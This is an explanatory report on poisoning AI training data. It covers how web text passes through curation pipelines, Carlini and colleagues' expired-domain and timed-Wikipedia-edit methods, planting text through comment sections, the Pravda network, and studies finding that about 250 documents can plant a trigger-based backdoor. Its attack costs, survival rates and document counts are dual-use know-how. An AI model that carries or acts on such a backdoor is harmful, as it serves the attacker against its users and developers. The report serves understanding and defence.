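# Data poisoning and anti-scraping tools: effects on AI training data and developers' duties

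## How training data is collected and what it means to corrupt it

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first cases to 2006 and 2008, when researchers corrupted the training data for worm detectors and spam filters. Poisoning matters more now because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text that developers copy from the public web, where anyone can publish.

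Artists and website owners who object to the copying of their work also use data poisoning and similar tools. Some alter the pixels of their images. Others trap crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically, or serve them junk text. Whether any of this affects a model depends on how its developer collects, processes and trains on web pages.

### From web page to model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training it learns to predict the next token from the ones before it, a task that *Blu-WERP* describes as simple but broadly useful: *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) also stresses how much the result depends on the cleaning of the raw text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next, then

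perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

Suppose a mechanic publishes a page on adjusting bicycle brakes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the path such a page would take into a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute releases its training data and code as well as its models, while most developers disclose far less.

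A crawler first fetches the page and stores the raw file. The site may have a robots.txt file listing pages that crawlers should not fetch, but a crawler can ignore it. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. The Olmo team took 104 of its snapshots, ending on 31 December 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents. For scientific PDFs, the team ran its own crawler, which identified itself, obeyed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls.

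Developers then curate the pages. Software strips out each page's code and keeps the text. Simple rules then filter out pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages with no English. In the Olmo case, these rules removed 84.6% of the collection and left 38.8 billion documents. Deleting exact copies reduced that to 12.8 billion. Deleting near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different headers, left 9.8 billion. A last pass over repeated passages left 9.7 billion, fewer than one in 25 of the documents originally collected.

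The Olmo team then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. A classifier scored each page's quality by comparing it with samples of chatbot-style answers and plain-language explanations. The team dropped pages with low scores and repeated pages with high scores up to seven times in the training set, so the brake page might appear several times or not at all. None of these steps checked whether a page was true, so if the mechanic explained the wrong procedure clearly, the page could score as well as a correct one.

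Other developers follow much the same order. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. Its developers processed Common Crawl data up to October 2025 with a blocklist of malicious domains, a language filter, a classifier for prohibited content, deduplication and two further quality filters. The content classifier screens for policy violations, not subtle factual errors.

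Pretraining is the first long training run, mostly on this web text. For Olmo 3 it covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Each passage slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Afterwards, the brake page's influence is mixed with that of everything else, and the page no longer exists in the model as a separate document that someone could look up and delete.

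The Olmo team added a shorter training stage, called midtraining, on 100 billion selected tokens. About 22% of these came from high-quality Common Crawl pages. Another 5.9% came from Reddit discussions that a different model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions, so web text can enter training with its original wording changed.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Developers train the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reward it for good results on set tasks. Outsiders have much less influence over this stage. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that a stranger can attack pretraining by putting content on the web, but attacking post-training requires access to a later part of the developer's own process. An attacker could get that access without breaking into the developer's systems.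 Developers often buy post-training examples from outside contractors, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors.

### What counts as poisoning

In data security, provenance is the record of where data came from, when it was captured and what was done to it. Training data has integrity if it matches that record and nobody has corrupted it. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with partner agencies from four countries, asks organizations to guard against both data that is already bad when it arrives and data that someone changes later in storage. It adds that nobody can assume a web-scale dataset is clean.

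Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data and inserts or modifies samples in it. Intent also matters, so a mechanic's honest mistake about brakes is not poisoning, even though a model may learn it in the same way.

Attackers who poison data pursue three rather different aims, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

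A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker wants the trigger to work reliably and the model to seem normal without it. Backdoors are hard to find by ordinary testing because, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) explains, accuracy on clean inputs stays intact. Creating a backdoor can also take very little material. In the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 documents were enough.

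An attacker who plants a belief wants the model to repeat a false or slanted claim to anyone who raises the subject, or to bring up a product or cause unprompted, so the attack needs no secret trigger. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Shu and colleagues added training examples that mentioned chosen content and found that the trained models mentioned it too. They added the examples during instruction tuning, a part of post-training, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a web page could have the same effect.

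The third aim is untargeted poisoning, which makes the model worse in general. The classic method in older systems is label flipping, where the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels, such as marking spam as "safe". This kind of damage is hard to hide because the model should show higher perplexity on uncorrupted text and lower test scores, and its developer has good reason to check both before release.

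NIST's taxonomy also sorts attacks by the harm to the AI system. An integrity violation, such as a backdoor or a planted belief, makes the system produce outputs that serve the attacker. An availability breakdown denies people timely and reliable use of the system. Vassilev and colleagues put general damage under availability because a model that fails at everything is no longer a usable service. This can be confusing, since the attacker still works by corrupting data.

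A tarpit is a tool that traps a crawler in an endless set of generated pages, using up its time and bandwidth. This is an attack on availability that takes place before training, while data is being collected. If the developer discards the pages, the only harm is the wasted time and bandwidth, and neither the training data nor any model is affected. If the developer keeps them, the tarpit has also supplied bad training data.

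### Who does it and why

Criminals have the clearest use for backdoors, because a backdoored model that writes software or acts on a user's behalf can give them access to other people's computers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites research by Sun and colleagues, who showed the danger by making code-search models return buggy or even vulnerable code.

States more plausibly want to influence beliefs. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that networks of pro-Kremlin websites published propaganda in bulk before chatbots were popular, and that at least one such site has used AI to publish more. NPR also describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked in English. The researchers link this to state control of the media.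 If they are right, a government can change what models say by shaping most of the text in a language, even if it has no plan to attack AI. This is a borderline case of poisoning and may fall outside the definition.

Commercial and political promoters make it even harder to say what counts as poisoning. Companies now pay for "AI engine optimisation", which means writing web content so that AI systems will mention a brand. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews (*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, 2026) that "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective. The two use much the same method but differ in whether the content is honest and whether its author would be happy for readers to know its purpose.

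Artists and site owners mostly want to be left alone, and would be satisfied if developers left their work out of training data. An illustrator may add an image cloak to stop a model from imitating their style. The cloak is a set of small pixel changes that people barely notice but that mislead a model trained on the picture. A site owner may want to stop crawlers from increasing the hosting bill.

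Activists who want AI development to fail depend on developers collecting and keeping their material. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes their goal as feeding future systems enough bad material to make them less useful. Some, such as the Poison Fountain project, supply faulty text to other people's websites. Others post jokes on Reddit, one of which led to the best-known incident of 2026.

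### False pages that a chatbot reads while answering

Many AI products search the web when a user asks a question and give the pages they find to a model, which writes an answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The pages are part of the model's input for that answer only and don't change its parameters. Researchers sometimes also use the word "poisoning" for attacks on this step, which makes them easy to confuse with attacks on training data. For example, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a backdoor attack that plants a few entries in the database a model searches and involves no training.

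In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary, Search Assist, displayed the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group that began in January and had about 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. In the group's story, Vice President JD Vance had bitten Trump, who died on 7 June. A website called WKNA49 then published the story as news. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that appears to run largely on AI, though Tom's Guide took it for an official news channel. WKNA49's article made the hoax look corroborated, and Search Assist cited it along with an unrelated ABC News report, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). DuckDuckGo fixed the result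 and said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked".

The evidence suggests that the false answer came from a false article Search Assist found on the web, not from corrupted training. DuckDuckGo explains in its help pages that Search Assist scans the web for relevant content and generates its answers from the sources it cites, so a false article among those sources would be enough to explain the error. Several accounts nevertheless blamed corrupted training. AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model had "absorbed" the information, and *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, also blamed data poisoning.

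The dates also make training an unlikely source of the error. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reported the error on 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death, and noted that DuckDuckGo relies on ready-made models from Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI. For the hoax to have come from training, one of those companies would have had to crawl the posts, curate them, train a model on them and deploy it within about three weeks. The web data for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* ended about six months before its makers described the model, and for Olmo 3 the gap was nearly a year. The repair is further evidence against training, because DuckDuckGo could change its own search product but could not retrain other companies' models. Asking the same models about Trump's death with web access switched off would test this directly. If they still reported rabies, training would become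 a plausible source of the error.

Chatbots can read false pages and still answer correctly. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and they left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. AI summaries on search pages did worse than the chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to debunk the falsehoods. The sample is small and entirely in English, and Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. Still, given these results, the rabies answer looks more like a weakness of some search products than a sign that models in general had learned propaganda.

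The rabies posts could still become training data for a later model. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is clearly satire, so a crawler may collect the posts. They would then have to pass filtering, deduplication and quality scoring, and any that remained would be mixed with a very large amount of text that contradicts their claim that Trump died of rabies.

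## How planted material gets into a training set

The people who posted the rabies story cannot ensure that it reaches a future model. For years, most researchers studying poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set, and studied what happened to the model. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get chosen material into a real dataset.

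### Expired domains and timed edits

The first way exploited how researchers published image datasets. LAION-400M, which developers used to train models on images and text together, listed the web addresses of about 400 million images with a caption for each, but did not include the images. Anyone training on it had to fetch each image from its original website, perhaps years after the dataset's maintainers had made the list. If an image had changed since then, the developer got the new image with the old caption.

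An attacker could make such changes by buying lapsed domain names. At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, a similar dataset, cost about $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is roughly 40,000 images, far more than an attack needs. When Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it, the model mislabeled a chosen image 60% of the time.

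These lists were still vulnerable despite their age because people kept downloading them. The team bought a few of the lapsed domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack and found none. The closest match was a domain reseller that returned advertisements in place of the old pictures.

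The second way was to time an edit to Wikipedia. Developers usually train on the snapshots that Wikipedia releases, not on the live site. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot software copies an article during those minutes, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently. The software went through articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. From records of past edits, they calculated that an attacker could have got false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Across 35 other languages, the median was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below these figures. An attacker targeting a single subject, however, would need to alter only a handful of articles.

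Dataset maintainers did more about the first problem than the second. Six image datasets began to publish hashes, fingerprints computed from each file that no longer match if the file changes, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot until trusted editors had repaired it. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper describes these fixes only as proposals.

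Neither method reaches much of the data used to train language models today. Common Crawl stores the text of each page along with its address, so someone who buys a domain later can't change the archived copy. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection the Allen Institute used to train Olmo 3. Nearly all the rest comes from ordinary web pages, and an attacker owns very few of those.

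### Comments on other people's pages

Many websites let strangers add text at the bottom of a page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined whether an attacker could use comment sections to reach training data in bulk. Such an attacker could post automatically on a great many sites, but would not know which pages a crawler would fetch or which ones a developer would keep. The paper therefore estimates a probability for a page drawn at random from a crawl:

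P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The first factor is the chance that the page has comments. The second is the chance that a comment on such a page remains after software strips out the page's code and menus. The third is the chance that the page, with the comment in it, then passes the developer's filters.

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with short planted ones, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the text-extraction software that the Olmo team had used. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases. Then they applied Olmo 3's filters. The simple rules on length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of what remained, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest, which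 comes to 5.5% overall. So

P(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

About one attempt in 740 would succeed. An attacker would therefore need roughly 186,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.001345) to place 250 documents, the number that was enough for a backdoor in the experiments mentioned earlier.

That number counts randomly sampled pages, more than 96% of which have no comments. An attacker who skipped those would have to post on only about 6,300 pages, which automated software could easily do.

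A page that shows comments may not accept new ones from a stranger. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and they survived processing as often as the others, the number of random pages needed would rise to about 820,000, but the number of successful posts needed would still be about 6,300. The estimate also doesn't account for comments that moderators would delete before a crawler arrived.

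As the paper points out, 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. But an attacker would reach 0.13% only by trying every page in the archive. The comparison shows how much of the web is open to comments, but doesn't predict what any one attacker could do.

The wording of the planted comments made little difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, so one short comment hardly changes the score. The filters therefore do little to screen individual comments.

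Repetition might matter more. The Olmo team's last cleaning step removed passages that appeared on many pages, while Graf and colleagues tested only the removal of duplicate documents. If someone posted the same comment thousands of times, the Olmo team's stricter step would probably remove many of the copies.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training, as the Olmo team did with Reddit discussions. To test how this affects planted material, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed every filter and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

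| Planted material | Documents in which it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Harmful answer to a dangerous request | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than a rival | 65.3% |
| Trigger phrase attached to a dangerous request | 6.7% |
| Random characters | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of a question | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed most of the odd strings that backdoors depend on but left most of the ordinary claims. This weakens the calculation above, because the 250-document figure comes from backdoor experiments. An attacker would need many more than 186,000 attempts to plant a backdoor if the developer rewrites its data. A planted belief would get through more easily, but we can't infer from the 250 figure how many documents a belief requires. In separate training runs, Graf and colleagues found that planted comparisons shifted small models' preferences.

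Adverts that networks place automatically fail as a route into training data, although anyone can pay to run them on thousands of sites at once. Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, before a browser runs the scripts that fetch the adverts. Graf and colleagues checked 330,567 pages with more than a million advertising slots and found no text adverts, and 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser so that the adverts would appear. About three-quarters of the slots now held a separate frame whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. A few slots contained readable text, but it was all Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, not advertisers' writing. The test did not cover sponsored articles, which publishers put on the page itself and which could still get through.

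The study was a simulation. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on test websites they ran themselves, because a live test could harm real sites and models. They also used only one set of filters, Olmo 3's. Commercial developers run their own crawlers and filters, and because the three factors multiply, a change to any one of them changes the result in proportion. The chance of planted comments getting through would be close to zero for a developer that stripped out comments first, but could easily be several times higher than in the study for one with looser filters.

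### The Pravda network

The best-known possible example of a real campaign to plant material is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It began in April 2022, and the French government agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024. Hardly anyone reads it, and one of its English sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

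In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suggested why the network published so much for so few readers. It estimated that the network produced at least 3 million articles a year and warned that these were "poised to flood" language models with pro-Kremlin content, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". In its report, the group inferred the network's purpose but did not measure any change in a model.

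The most quoted figure came a month later, from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and the rest did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles.

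NewsGuard also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a roundtable there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This is good evidence that somebody wants to do so, but NewsGuard describes Dougan as a source of claims that the network spread, not as the person who runs it.

NewsGuard opened its report by accusing the network of infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, meaning the pages they find while answering. It later described how saturating training data with disinformation makes a model more likely to repeat it. News coverage confused the two kinds of data. For example, Meduza (2025), an independent Russian news site, quoted the phrase "retrieved data" under a headline that said the network had flooded training data.

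The answers that NewsGuard published seem to come from live search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article about a staged video of Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. The article was dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard released its report on 6 March. As with the rabies story, that is too short a time for the claim to have come from training. Two of the ten chatbots don't cite sources, and they also repeated false claims. These two are more relevant to whether the claims entered training data, but NewsGuard did not publish results for individual chatbots, and a model may also repeat a falsehood because the question was worded as if it were true.

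Academic researchers soon challenged the 33% figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not released its full set of prompts, had used some prompts designed to get around safety filters, and had counted answers that repeated a claim with a warning attached. They ran their own test in April 2025, putting 13 plain yes-or-no questions to four chatbots, several times each, from Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited Pravda sites, and only four of those did so to support a falsehood.

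Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources barely cover. If a search on such a subject returns only Pravda articles, the chatbot will draw on them. All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, and none in answers to broad ones, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine.

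This is persuasive evidence about search, and it suggests that ordinary users will rarely encounter the network's claims. It is much weaker evidence about training. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would lead chatbots to cite Pravda on broad questions too, but a model that had absorbed a claim in training could repeat it without citing anything, so counting citations would miss the effect. The low rate of false answers they found is better evidence, though it comes from 13 questions, all in English, and they call the study preliminary.

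Later studies support the idea that coverage and language matter a great deal. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. That is far above 5%, but the study deliberately chose subjects where the models would find few other sources.

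Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election for *LLM grooming, measured*. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time when answering in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Citing these sources does not necessarily mean endorsing them. Such citations did not increase as the election approached, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants search.

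The network's pages are present in the raw data used for training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl and found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab concludes that this "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers on Russian foreign policy, which is more confidence than the evidence justifies. A single monthly crawl holds about 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it. If they survived curation as often as the average page did for Olmo 3, about 1,500 would be left. DFRLab cites the 250-document result to show that small numbers can matter, but that result concerns backdoors, not beliefs about a much-discussed war.

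DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from the Pravda pages. The training data for the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab did test older propaganda by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The crawler saved empty pages from some Chinese propaganda sites because scripts loaded their articles, as they do adverts.

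These results show that propaganda can pass from the web into a model, but that its presence in Common Crawl is a poor predictor of whether it will. Reciting an article is also a demanding test, since a model may pick up a slant from thousands of pages without being able to recite any of them.

Pravda's claims can also reach a model through Wikipedia, which developers tend to trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the network's sites. The outlets that Pravda copies are a much larger source. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted 8.26 million pages from Russian state media in the English part of FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl. That is about 200 times the number of Pravda pages DFRLab found, although Li and colleagues count a page again each time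 it appears in a new crawl.

State media do seem to influence models through training. In *State media control influences large language models*, the *Nature* study that NPR described, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found text from Chinese state-coordinated media in training sets. When they trained a model further on such text, it became more favourable to China's government. Nobody has yet reported such an experiment for Pravda. A fair version would train two copies of a model, one with the Pravda pages and one without, and keep RT and the other original outlets in both. Without that control, researchers could easily credit Pravda with an effect that came from the outlets it copies.

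*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers, without waiting for proof, removed the Pravda network's domains and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data. Blocking domains doesn't remove the same claims from other sites, so the developers also filtered their Russian-language text by topic.

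## How few documents can plant a hidden trigger

Planted text that gets past a developer's filters is still a tiny part of a model's training data. Researchers long assumed that this protected large models, because they expected an attacker to need a fixed share of the data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) mostly used a poison rate of 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of moderate length. Larger models usually train on more text, so if the required share were fixed, the attack would become harder as models grow.

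*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays roughly constant as models grow, at least for a simple backdoor. The 250-document figure comes from this paper.

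### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean text, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and trained each version three times with different random settings, for a total of 72 models.

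The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, may show up reliably only after further training.

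The team tested each model by giving it 300 passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of its output. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. No model learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size learned it from 250, and their perplexity rose by more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

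420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's data.

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens, about 22 times as large a share, yet the backdoor was no stronger. Anthropic's charts show a final rise of about 240 for the smallest model and at least 400 for the other three. With 500 documents, the four sizes behaved almost identically throughout training. In the two largest models, the gibberish began to appear after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which suggests the runs with 100 fell just short.

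The result covers a wide range, but commercial training runs are well outside it. JoyAI-LLM Flash, for example, trained on about 80 times as many tokens as the largest model in the study. 250 such documents would make up 0.000002% of a dataset that size. Souly and colleagues didn't test the backdoor at that scale, but they found that a twentyfold increase in model size made no difference, which gives some reason to expect it to work there too.

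### Why the number of documents could matter more than their share

Developers train a model in gradient steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of text and changes the model's parameters so that it would predict that batch slightly better. Clean text without the trigger doesn't show the model what should follow the trigger, so adding more of it need not undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution from the added clean text.

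Souly and colleagues examined this more closely with Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published saved copies from many points in training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied how often batches contained poisoned examples and what share of each such batch was poisoned. For poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

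When each batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Fifty poisoned examples in one batch contribute to only one step, but spread across fifty batches they contribute to fifty. In another Pythia test, which used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, the model needed about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples at 1,024 per batch. The hypothesis could explain why this number is so much larger than 250, though the two experiments also used different models and backdoors.

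Anthropic questions how useful the finding is to attackers. It argues that the hard part is getting chosen text into the data at all, and that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. If the gradient-step hypothesis is right, though, a longer page would help much less than more pages, unless the developer's software happened to split it and spread the pieces across many batches.

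The backdoor also faded as the team trained the Pythia models further on clean text. The models had learned to switch language almost every time the trigger appeared, but the success rate slowly fell over at least 1,700 more steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, though they found no clear pattern in only three cases. In one run, the model also stopped reacting to phrases that resembled the trigger. This made the weakened backdoor harder to set off by accident, which would make it harder for a developer to notice.

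### Different backdoors need different numbers

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of examples. They taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how much poison the attack needed. The equation that best fitted their results was

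success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p),

where n is the total number of examples and p is the number of poisoned ones. Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for p gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data therefore adds about four examples to what the attacker needs. The team warns that slightly different data could have produced a different equation, so it is a summary of these runs and not a general law.

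The developer's settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch language, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to get a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But when they changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each gradient step, the number ranged from 20 with the largest steps to 90 with the smallest. Poisoned examples mostly failed when they came at the start of fine-tuning, because the clean examples that followed erased their effect.

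Other fine-tuning studies also find that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but they disagree on the threshold. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 for models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, testing a backdoor designed to make an agent take hidden actions through its software tools. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and it worked often only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, success depended on the run's random settings.

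The effect of model size is less consistent. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several backdoors on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent trend with size. For example, a backdoor that changed the sentiment of a model's answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion. These models came from different families, so something other than size may explain the different results.

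The finding that the number of documents needed is nearly constant is therefore best supported for one backdoor and one training method at a time. An attacker with a different goal could easily need several times as many as 250.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Adding more clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where it turned nearly harmless poison into a working backdoor.

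In the main experiment, the team told Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users with one particular first name. The lists contained no German. When the team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists, that copy never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had produced for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the user's message contained the name, and never otherwise.

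A model can pick up a habit from text that shows no sign of it only if it starts out as a copy of the model that produced the text. Clarke and colleagues therefore repeated the test with visible poison, using bird names that went out of use long ago. After fine-tuning on 600 of these, with the trigger as the user's name, the models wrote like a person from the 19th century in at most 10% of their answers to users with that name. When the team added 20,000 current bird names under other users' names, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose to 71.9%.

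Their explanation is that poison on its own is ambiguous. Every poisoned example contains both the task, such as continuing a list, and the trigger, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the planted trait. It mostly links the trait to the task, and the trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. The team expresses this in a simple statistical model:

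L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n)).

L is the fraction of the trait that passes to the new model, p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03 no matter how much the developer adds.

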